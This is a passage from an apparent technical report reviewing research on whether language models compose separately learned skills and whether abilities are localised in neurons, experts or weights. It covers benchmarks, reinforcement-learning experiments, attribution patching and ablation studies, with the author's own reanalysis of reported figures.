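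Early tests left the question partly open. Skill-Mix, a benchmark by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model can write a text that combines several specified skills. As with Arora and Goyal's measure of competence, a good score doesn't require one skill to use the result of another. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes Skill-Mix with studies of linguistic composition and instead uses exercises on data structures, because these have exact answers and make the dependence between steps explicit.

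Two-hop questions, such as one asking for the birthplace of a film's director, make one step depend on another. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models handled simple sub-tasks but often struggled to combine them, and one in which writing out the intermediate steps reduced the problem. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may have seen the answer to a question about real people or films in its training text, so it could answer correctly without taking both steps. The paper therefore uses invented people in its own multi-step questions.

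### How much failure accumulated errors can explain

A model can fail a combined task because it gets an individual step wrong, even if it combines the steps perfectly. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes all of them with probability p^n. Only a success rate below p^n suggests that something else has also gone wrong.

A robot benchmark shows how much the baseline matters. *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five manipulation policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It divided tabletop work into motor skills, such as pushing, pouring and stacking, and instruction skills, such as picking out an object by its colour or position. For each of two robots, the researchers trained every policy on 15 single-skill tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each, and then tested it on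 12 combinations it had never practised. One combination, pushing the triangular block that is left of the cylinder into a marked area, takes one motor skill and two instruction skills.

With a one-armed robot, the best policy, Pi0.5, had an average partial-credit score of 83.3 per cent on the separate skills that each combination needs, but only 30.4 per cent on the combinations themselves. It completed the whole task in 15.8 per cent of its attempts at the combinations.

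Partial credit is not a probability of success, so it can't go into the formula. The rates of complete success on single tasks can. Pi0.5 completed 46.2 per cent of its attempts at motor tasks and 94.3 per cent at instruction tasks. For a combination of one motor skill and two instruction skills, the baseline is 0.462 × 0.943 × 0.943, or 41 per cent. Ten of the one-armed robot's 12 combinations have this form, and the other two need a second motor skill, which lowers their baseline to 19 per cent. The two-armed robot has nine combinations of the first form, two with a second motor skill and one with a third instruction skill. Averaging over all 12 tasks gives these figures:

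| Robot | Success on motor tasks | Success on instruction tasks | Baseline for combinations | Measured success on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 46.2% | 94.3% | 37% | 15.8% |
| Two arms | 45.0% | 71.4% | 20% | 16.7% |

With one arm, the policy succeeded less than half as often as accumulated errors would predict. With two arms, the difference is small enough to be chance, given 120 attempts per measured rate. Accumulated error may therefore explain most of the failure on the two-armed robot but not on the one-armed robot. These predictions are rough because they use average rates for motor skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They also count some failures twice, since the instruction tests already involve picking up and placing an object. Correcting for that would raise both predicted rates and widen their gaps with the measured rates.

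Wu and colleagues have their own measure, the compositional failure share, which attributes 73.7 per cent of the failure with one arm and 56.8 per cent with two arms to composition. It uses partial credit throughout, and any negative result counts as zero:

share = (average score on the separate skills − score on the combination) / (1 − score on the combination)

Because the formula compares the combined score with the average of the separate success rates instead of their product, it counts accumulated error as a failure of composition. Suppose a task has three steps, each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Partial credit then averages 65 per cent, and the formula attributes 43 per cent of the failure to composition, even though combining the steps added no difficulty.

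### Recalling one fact and reading another

Cheng and colleagues designed a test in which longer chains of steps can't explain the failures. They invented biographies that use 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and business partner. Their main model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-1.5B, had to recall some relations from training and read others in a text supplied with the question. For example, to find what the business partner of a company's new chief editor does for a living, the model might read who the editor is and recall the rest. Every question takes two to five steps, and the mix of lengths is the same for questions that need only recall, only reading or both.

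The researchers first used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, and tested the models on familiar relations in sequences they had not seen. A model trained only on recall answered 82.3 per cent of recall questions correctly, and one trained only on reading answered 95.5 per cent of reading questions correctly. If combining the skills added no difficulty, scores on mixed questions of the same length should fall between these figures. A model trained on both skills, but on no mixed questions, answered only 28.2 per cent of the mixed questions correctly. The comparison is slightly inexact because the separate scores come from models that each learned one skill, but accumulated error can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

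Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and training favours attempts that end in a correct answer. The table gives scores on mixed questions after different kinds of training. A "seen sequence" also occurs in the mixed training questions, but about different people.

| Training | Seen sequence | New sequence of familiar relations | At least one unfamiliar relation |
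|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills only | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Supervised, separate skills, then reinforcement learning on separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Supervised, separate skills, then reinforcement learning on mixed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, mixed questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Supervised, separate skills and mixed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

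More practice on the separate skills did not improve the score on new sequences, whereas 12,800 mixed questions more than doubled it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combined skills, but only in a model that already has the separate skills. They have good evidence for this condition, because models that had learned only recall or only reading did not generalise well after the same reinforcement learning. This is what one would expect if a connection can form only between skills the model already has.

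The case for reinforcement learning itself is weaker, because it relies mainly on the last column. A model trained on recall answered only 3.7 per cent of recall questions about unfamiliar relations correctly, so a low score in that column may reflect a missing skill. The middle column is a better test of combination, and in it supervised training on all three kinds of question did about as well as reinforcement learning. A comparison over three training runs gave a similar result. The average on new sequences was 66.3 per cent when reinforcement learning followed supervised training on separate skills, and 67.5 per cent when it followed supervised training on mixed questions.

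The location of the mistakes also changed after reinforcement learning. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, 86 per cent of first mistakes before training came at a reading step, on average less than a fifth of the way along the chain. After training, 70 per cent came at a recall step, almost three quarters of the way along. Reading is the easier skill when the two are tested separately, so the mistakes before training suggest that the model had trouble using it within a mixed chain. The mistakes after training fell mostly on the harder skill, as expected of a model that combines skills well and makes ordinary errors.

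The trained model answered 75 per cent of two-step questions correctly when the sequence of relations was new. If errors at each step were independent, this would imply 87 per cent accuracy per step and 49 per cent accuracy on five-step questions. The model scored 67 per cent on five-step questions, so its errors did not accumulate in this way, although the figure is uncertain because such questions are rare in the data.

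### What practice on single skills leaves out

He and colleagues compared practice on single skills with practice on combinations, using reinforcement learning for both. Their exercises use data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-skill exercise, a model might receive the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined exercise, it would then delete the number at position 0, insert 5 at position 1 and report the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

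Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. They trained both on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences. On sequences that alternated insertions and deletions, training on single operations brought little or no gain over the original model, and the same was true for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

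The gap was largest on a branching task, building a segment tree. A model must split a list of numbers into halves, repeat this for each half, and merge the summaries of the parts. All versions of the model performed almost perfectly on the separate operations. On the full task, the copy trained on single operations did little better than the original model, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on full tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply on longer lists.

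A sequence contains many operations, so the second copy got more practice in each training step. That could explain part of its advantage in the simpler exercises, but it poorly explains the advantage on the segment tree, where the separate skills were already close to perfect.

He and colleagues explain the results with an upper limit on failure:

probability of failing the combined task ≤ C × error rate on single-skill problems

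C measures how badly the single-skill problems match the situations that arise during a combined task, where a situation is a skill together with the input it receives. Each situation has a ratio, which is the expected number of times it arises in a correct solution divided by its share of the single-skill problems. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a correct solution involves, on average, two deletions from a list that has just grown, but only one single-skill problem in a hundred has that form. C is then at least 200, and an error rate of 1 per cent on the single-skill problems guarantees nothing about the combined task.

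Single-skill practice tends to leave gaps at the switch from one skill to another. In single-skill problems, each operation starts from a list given in the question, but in a combined task, a deletion may have to start from a list that an insertion has just produced. A model can practise both operations thoroughly and rarely meet that kind of input. Branching creates a different gap, because two operations can be ready at once and the model has to choose which to do first. Single-skill problems never require that choice, so a model with a perfect score on them could still fail the combined task.

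The theory also shows why a score below p^n doesn't prove that a connection is missing. For example, a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into a list in order might fail only when inserting 10 into a list that already holds 1 to 9. It would score 90 per cent on single insertions drawn evenly from the ten cases. If its errors were independent, it would have a 35 per cent chance of completing the sequence, but it fails every time because every sequence includes the case it gets wrong. The fault is in the skill of inserting, and the separate test understates it. To rule this out, researchers have to test each skill on the inputs it receives from other skills.

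Other results are ambiguous in the same way. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately with reinforcement learning and often scored above 69 per cent on each. If errors were independent, a model with 69 per cent on each skill would solve about 48 per cent of problems that need both, but the models failed to combine the skills in almost all cases. They may have lacked a connection between the skills, or one skill may have been unreliable when applied to the other's output. In a small test of tool use by He and colleagues, practice with requests for one function call transferred poorly to requests for several. Those calls run in parallel and need not use one another's results, so this failure may have little to do with composition as defined here.

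### Skills that a model learns from the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested whether 12 open language models could combine two simple tasks without further training. Each prompt contained examples of both tasks and of their combination, followed by a new combined problem. In one of the nine task pairs, a star before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The models could already find opposites and reorder words, but they had to learn from the prompt which sign stood for which operation.

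Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt helped, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually hurt performance. The average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5 per cent as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Models often carried out only one of the two tasks, especially when the prompt contained more examples of that task. Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably help. Given "Grow Respect", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as the first step. It then only had to swap the words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again and finished with "Respect Grow".

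The researchers then numbered the steps and placed each simple example within the sequence. An example of swapping, for instance, became steps 2 and 3 of a chain with a blank step 1. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combination, the 12 models' average accuracy was 63.6 per cent without intermediate results, 66.7 per cent with them and 73.4 per cent when the steps were also numbered. Numbering raised accuracy in 11 models. In the other, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 92.2 to 91.3 per cent.

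The numbers contained no new information about opposites or swapping and indicated only where each skill belonged, so the gain supports the relational view for skills that a model picks up from its prompt. The experiment comes close to changing only the connections between skills while keeping the skills constant. But its scope is narrow because the tasks are artificial and the researchers left out the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-5.

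### Whether composing is one more skill

Suppose a model reliably reads tables and adds percentages, even when given the exact inputs that one step would pass to the next, but fails a question that requires both skills. An advocate of the relational view will say that the model lacks a connection between them. An advocate of the component view can reply that it lacks a third skill, composing, which consists of choosing the next step, keeping the intermediate result and using it where it belongs. If a small set of the model's parts does this for many different tasks, composing is one more component.

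A failure by itself fits both explanations, so the low scores in *OMEGA* and in the first row of the table on recall and reading don't help to choose between them. Testing whether practice carries over is more informative. Practice in combining some skills should help a model combine others if composing is a general skill, but should help little if every pair of skills needs its own link.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model can learn to combine skills. Their task is to predict what a function does to a string of characters. One function might reverse the string and another add a letter, and the combined problem applies the second to the output of the first. The model is fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. A co-author's published data include reinforcement learning problems at levels 1 and 2 and test problems at level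 8, where a higher level means more nested functions. Yuan and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills by composing old ones, whereas critics hold that it mostly makes the model's existing strategies more frequent.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) obtained a conflicting result in *Select and Improve*. They taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10 under scrambled names, so that it couldn't rely on familiar sums. It learned to carry out a series of operations and to work backwards from a result to an unknown starting number. The combined problems chained several of these exercises, with later ones using the answers to earlier ones. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on chains of three to five when the supervised examples had included chains of two. When those examples had included no chains, the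 same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model had the separate skills.

This result seems to directly support the view that composing is a skill of its own, since the model could extend it but not acquire it from nothing. But there may be a simpler explanation. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if the model failed every attempt at a chain, training had no successful attempt to favour. The model that learned recall and reading separately already answered about 28 per cent of mixed questions on new sequences correctly, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward. The studies may therefore conflict because their models differed in how often they succeeded by luck before reinforcement learning started.

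The arithmetic experiment also shows that choosing a skill can matter as much as having it. On problems with six to nine operations, a model trained on both forward and backward methods scored 47.0 per cent before reinforcement learning and 95.7 per cent after it. Models trained on only one method reached 58.3 per cent (forward) and 50.8 per cent (backward). Most of the two-method model's gain came from matching the method to the problem, although it also became better at the backward method. Proponents of the component view would count this choice as part of composing skills, and here it improved quickly once both methods were available.

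Training on short chains of problems also helped models solve longer ones in *Composition-RL* (2026). The method joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three than models trained on ordinary problems. The score rose from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent for one with 30 billion. But this training also raised scores on standard tests, so the models may just have become better at solving each problem. If errors are independent, a rise in the smaller model's success rate per problem from 74 to 89 per cent would be enough to produce its gain.

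Transfer to longer chains is also a weak test of a general skill, because the same skills recur. The transfer to new sequences that Cheng and colleagues found is a weak test too, since all the sequences involve recalling and reading, and one good link between those two skills could work for every relation. A stronger test would teach a model four skills, let it practise combining two of them and then ask it to combine the other two. When He and colleagues tried new tasks after practice on combinations, they saw only modest improvement, but those tasks required skills that the model had not practised, so the result doesn't show whether the ability to combine skills transfers.

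Other evidence suggests that some arrangements of skills are harder to compose than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded on tree shapes absent from training, which supports the idea of a reusable composing skill. But they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees that lean to the right, even at the same depth. A single composing skill could still exist, but its success would depend on how the steps fit together, which is part of what the relational view claims.

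*OMEGA* likewise suggests that skills combine after joint practice only when they are conceptually similar and well learned. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a more favourable reading. It argues that reinforcement learning does better than supervised training on unfamiliar problems because models recombine reusable modules. On this account, a model's success depends on both the modules and a process that selects among them.

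The segment tree result is the best evidence here that a model can lack something beyond its separate skills, because those skills were almost perfect and the model still failed the whole task. The missing element could be a set of links specific to that task or a more general ability to keep track of branches. If it is general, it counts as a skill by this report's definition, because one can test it with steps so easy that other errors are unlikely. Being a skill would not make it a component, because it may depend on thousands of parts throughout the network.

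## What fails when parts of a model are removed

Researchers can test whether an ability depends on a few parts of a network or on thousands by removing parts and measuring what the model can no longer do. In this method, called ablation, they remove or overwrite a component's activity while the model runs. In this section, parts range from a single weight to a whole expert, and connections are the routes between them.

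An experimenter can set a neuron's activity to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts or its value on a different input. The choice affects the result. If the neuron's activity is never zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero gives later layers a signal unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. A value from another input is more natural but may carry false information. In the price example, a neuron's value from a table where row 5 costs 50 could push the model towards 60, which is worse than giving it no price.

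A loss on one task is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage harms some tasks. A double dissociation is better evidence. For example, removing one group of neurons harms grammar but not arithmetic, while removing another group does the reverse. Experimenters also remove the same number of parts at random to check whether the damage depends on which parts they chose.

### Estimating the effect of every neuron

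A large model has more than a million neurons, so removing them one at a time would take more than a million runs for each question. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once by comparing two versions of the question. Suppose the item in row 5 costs 80 in the original version and 50 in the alternative, so the right answers are 96 and 60. Each neuron then gets a score:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

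The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for 96 over 60 changes as the neuron's activity changes. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The score estimates how far the preference for 96 would fall if the neuron took its alternative value. A neuron that reacts to the price but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

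A neuron also scores zero if its activity is the same in both versions, however important it is to the task. Neurons that help the model recognise a table would probably get low scores here, because both versions contain a table. The method therefore finds the neurons that carry the difference between the two versions, which may be a small part of what the task requires.

The formula also assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activity. If a later component responds fully when either of two neurons is active, a small change in one of them makes no difference, and both may score close to zero.

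### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a separate network of regions in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not tested many of the individual tasks on people. Each task consists of paired questions that differ in one detail. A language pair might contrast "the key is" with "the keys are", and an arithmetic pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16.

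Earlier studies had looked for a language network in models. According to Han and colleagues, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) selected neurons with a localizer, a neuroscience technique that compares responses to two kinds of input. The study showed that language tasks depend on these neurons, but it had mixed results when it extended the approach to reasoning. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) found some separation between circuits for linguistic form and circuits for uses of language such as reasoning and recalling facts. That study treated all reasoning as one category, whereas Han and colleagues divide it into three.

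The researchers examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons by attribution score (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

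The overlap is low even within a domain. If two tasks in the same domain have 1,000 top neurons each, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means they share about 229 and each has 771 the other lacks. For tasks in different domains, an overlap of 3.0 per cent means they share about 58. Two random sets of 1,000 from a million neurons would share only one on average, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. The domains are therefore better described as groups of tasks that share some neurons than as fixed modules that every task in a domain uses in full.

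Han and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these neurons by overwriting the top neurons for one task while the model performed a second task. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the overwritten neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
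|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs because it has so many tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain loss would be 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate social group is the weakest of the four.

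Tasks in one domain often share wording and format, which might lead any model to process them with similar neurons. To check whether this could explain the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. It answered both questions correctly in 77 per cent of language pairs, but in 3 to 9 per cent of pairs in the reasoning domains. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with more than four times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

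This control shows that the questions alone do not produce the full pattern. But learning to reason may not be what separates the neurons, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. Shared answer formats might also explain part of the overlap. The attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, so neurons that help produce a number could rank high in many arithmetic tasks even if those tasks involve different calculations. Similarity in sentence meaning accounted for some of the overlap, but tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than it predicted.

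### How much the models lose without those neurons

The size of the losses depends heavily on how the experimenter overwrites the neurons. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, overwriting them with values from the alternative question lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Average values lowered it by 8.0 points and zeros by 6.2. On language tasks, the losses were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points, respectively. On physical and social reasoning, neither averages nor zeros lowered accuracy by more than 4 points.

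Han and colleagues attribute the difference to alternative values actively misleading the model. The larger losses with alternative values show that the neurons carry information that can change the answer. The smaller losses with averages or zeros show that the model usually answers correctly without that information, so these neurons fail the test of whether removing a part destroys the ability. They do better on the test of whether removal leaves other abilities intact, since losses across domains stayed below 1.5 points with averages or zeros.

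Removing more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When the researchers overwrote the top 5 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons for a task, accuracy fell by 43.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The overlap analysis showed the same trend, with the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falling from 5.4 for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons to 1.4 for the top 5 per cent, though large sets also overlap more by chance. The separation between domains is clearest among the most influential neurons, and an ability also draws on many others that are less specific to it.

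Removing the language neurons lowered reasoning scores by less than a point, even though the reasoning questions are mostly in words and a model that couldn't read would fail them. The effect was small because the language tasks mostly involve choosing the right form of a word, and the method selected neurons for that choice. Neurons used to read the question could be equally active in both versions of a pair, in which case the method would not select them.

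In one demonstration, the researchers set the top 5 per cent of neurons for one domain in Qwen2.5-32B to zero and asked the model how heat changes a rubber band. With the language neurons zeroed, the answer had grammatical errors but its physics was correct. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons instead left the grammar intact but led to wrong conclusions. This is the double dissociation that the component view predicts, although a single question is weak evidence.

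### Communities that match no category of skill

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) reached a different result with larger parts. Their modules are whole weight matrices. Each layer has seven, four in its attention heads and three in its block of neurons. They studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related models with about 7 billion parameters each.

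They began with 53 skills from cognitive science, in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. GPT-3.5 decided which of these skills each question needed, using up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. For every dataset, the researchers then pruned a copy of the model by removing the weights whose loss should matter least for that dataset. They calculated how important each matrix was to the dataset and how strongly it was linked to each skill:

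importance = (1 − change in accuracy after pruning) × share of the matrix's weights that survive

link to a skill = sum over datasets of (number of questions needing the skill × importance)

Suppose 60 questions in a dataset need planning, pruning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a matrix keeps 80 per cent of its weights. The matrix's importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the dataset adds 60 × 0.72 = 43.2 to the matrix's link with planning.

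Two skills count as strongly linked if they have strong links to the same matrices. An algorithm then grouped the skills into communities, where skills are more strongly linked to each other than to skills in other communities. The communities matched the four categories no better than chance. Their scores on the adjusted Rand index ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 across all three models and every level of pruning, compared with the 0.78 that Han and colleagues found.

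Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the matrices into communities and found that each community had a distinct mix of skills. If the communities were specialised, training the one that matched a dataset should help more than training other matrices. They compared training the matching community, a random set of matrices of the same size, and the whole model. Training the whole model gave the highest accuracy. The matching community did no better than the random set, even though its weights changed more. These results suggest that skills are not rigidly localised, although one sentence in the paper's discussion describes them that way.

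Part of the mismatch may come from how the paper defines its links. If two skills occur in the same questions, the formula links them to the same matrices, whether or not the model handles them separately. For instance, a word problem might need both comprehension and reasoning, and the calculation cannot distinguish them. Some of the skill labels also suit a language model poorly. The list includes auditory processing speed and iconic memory (a brief memory for images), neither of which a text-only model would use.

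### Why the two studies disagree

The size of the parts could explain much of the disagreement. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models Han and colleagues studied, each layer has 28,672 neurons, and a task's top 0.1 per cent averages about 29 per layer. They found that the four domains use many of the same middle and late layers, but mostly different neurons within them. A measure that gives each matrix a single score would miss this separation, because the same matrix contains weights for neurons from several domains.

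The methods also measure different things. Comparing paired questions cancels out whatever both versions require and leaves the neurons that distinguish one answer from the other. Pruning for a dataset keeps the weights that help with the whole task, including those for reading the question and choosing among the options. Every dataset requires these general abilities, so pruning makes the datasets look more alike.

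Finally, the models differ in ability. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if it correctly answered both versions of at least 60 per cent of the pairs, and they analysed only the pairs it got right. Bhandari and colleagues used smaller, older models and set no such threshold. If separate groups of neurons form only as a model becomes good at reasoning, both results could be right. Applying attribution patching to the Llama models and summing the neuron scores within each matrix would help show which explanation matters most.

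The training experiment is weaker evidence about location than it seems. The random matrices were of the same type as the matching ones and only one or two layers away. All layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so a nearby matrix may be able to learn much the same adjustment. The experiment also tests where a model can learn an improvement, which may not be where it already performs the task.

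### Single weights and experts that ruin a model

The largest losses come from removing very small parts. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified individual weights whose removal ruins a model's ability to predict text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test by setting these weights to zero in five models. The table shows the effect on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

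| Model | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

The smaller loss in OLMo-7B understates the damage. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, roughly the difference between choosing among ten equally likely tokens and choosing among 42,000. The model could still often pick the best of four answers, but it had lost most of its ability to predict text.

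Subramanian and colleagues found that removing selected weights from five other models had no effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. However, they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause sudden spikes in activity. The result shows that a large weight need not be critical, but it doesn't rule out critical weights in those models.

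A small number of experts can be just as important. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's average score on a set of difficult reasoning tests fell from 69.4 to 4.0. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts out of more than 15,000 lowered the average from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing ten at random left it at 75.5. On math problems, the damaged Qwen model repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit.

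This is weaker evidence for the component view than it first appears. The three experts seem to hold the ability to reason, but they matter whatever the text is about, and they do their main work on the first token, before the model has read the question. The router sends that token strongly to these super experts, which add extremely large values to its residual stream. As a result, attention heads in later layers attend heavily to the first token.

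Such a token is called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to retrieve can put its weight on a sink without doing harm. Su and colleagues found that removing the three experts eliminated the large values and reduced attention to the sink by about 90 per cent. They attribute the model's collapse to this disruption. If they are right, the super experts support a process that most heads rely on, and may contain no knowledge of mathematics.

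A model with a different design may not need this support. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that a modified attention function called Softpick removes both the sinks and the large values without reducing what a model can represent. The developers of LongCat-Flash used additional training objectives to suppress them from the start. If models can reason without sinks, the ability to reason can't consist of producing them.

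### From "needed" to "located here"

Removing a calculator's battery stops it from adding, but the battery doesn't do the addition. Similarly, if a model fails when its super weights are removed, that doesn't show that those weights store its skills. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in activity in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Because their role is so constant, these weights are more likely to support the whole network than to store a particular skill.

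A component that supports many tasks can also look specialised if removing it harms some tasks more than others. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, with its extended reasoning switched off, lowered its score on ARC-Easy from 79.5 to 76.1. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, the score fell from 89.6 to 42.4. The larger drop could mean that these experts specialise in mathematics, but it could also arise because errors accumulate over long answers. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal error, a five-step answer has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one, while a 300-step answer has only a 5 per cent chance. Comparing tasks with answers of similar length would remove this problem.

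Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether training a model's important weights is a good way to teach it something new. When they trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, in sets of 100 to 8,192, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25 per cent. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, though this comparison rests on a single run. Training small, coordinated changes across whole attention matrices raised it to 66.9 per cent without altering the super weights.

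They suggest that super weights act as fixed amplifiers, and that changing one without adjusting the signals that reach it disrupts the rest of the network. The training experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because most of the weights it changed were large but had not been shown to be critical. Still, it supports the relational view in one respect, because even a critical weight has its useful effect only in combination with the weights around it.

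Conversely, a part can have a role even if removing it changes nothing. If two attention heads both carry the price of 80, for instance, the model can lose either one without harm. Bhandari and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention heads store some task knowledge redundantly in this way.

A model can also compensate for damage while it is running, which researchers call self-repair. For example, one head might supply the price only when the head that normally supplies it fails. Rescaling can have a similar effect. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so removing one large contribution makes the others relatively stronger. Researchers can check whether later components have compensated by measuring their activity before and after the removal.

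Removing parts together as well as separately gives more information than only removing them one at a time. The hypothetical losses below are for a model that normally answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and scores zero when it can't do the task.

| How parts A and B are related | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute independently | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
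| Each can replace the other | 0 points | 0 points | 90 points |
| B needs the output of A | 90 points | 90 points | 90 points |

The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the first row. In the second, testing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters. In the third, the separate losses add up to 180 points, twice the most the model could lose, so they can't be each part's share of the performance. The parts may be equally specialised in all three rows, and the pattern of losses depends on how they work together. With thousands of parts, researchers can't test every combination, so they must choose groups in advance, for example by looking for heads that carry information jointly.

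### Why modules and connections are not rivals

In the study of networks, a module is a group of parts with stronger links to one another than to the rest, so identifying a module requires looking at connections. Evidence for modules counts against the claim that an ability is spread evenly across a network, but it is compatible with the view that the ability lies in the connections between the parts inside a module.

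Bhandari and colleagues use a different kind of connection. They link two matrices in their network if both are important for the same skills, even if neither affects the other's output. Most matrices had links to several communities, which the paper describes as communication between the communities. But similar skill profiles can't establish communication.

Han and colleagues come closer to measuring interaction, because a neuron's gradient depends on everything between it and the answer. A neuron could lose its high score without changing if later layers stopped using its output. But the score doesn't show which route the signal takes, and the experiments overwrite neurons without cutting the links between them. Accuracy could drop by the same amount whether the neurons did the calculation or passed on a result from elsewhere.

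Their explanation for why modules form also relies on connections. In their example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require working out who could have committed the crime, what each suspect wanted and whether a bullet could have come through the window. Separate neurons for each calculation would keep them from interfering with one another and let the model improve at one without disrupting the others. The model would still have to combine the results to name the culprit.

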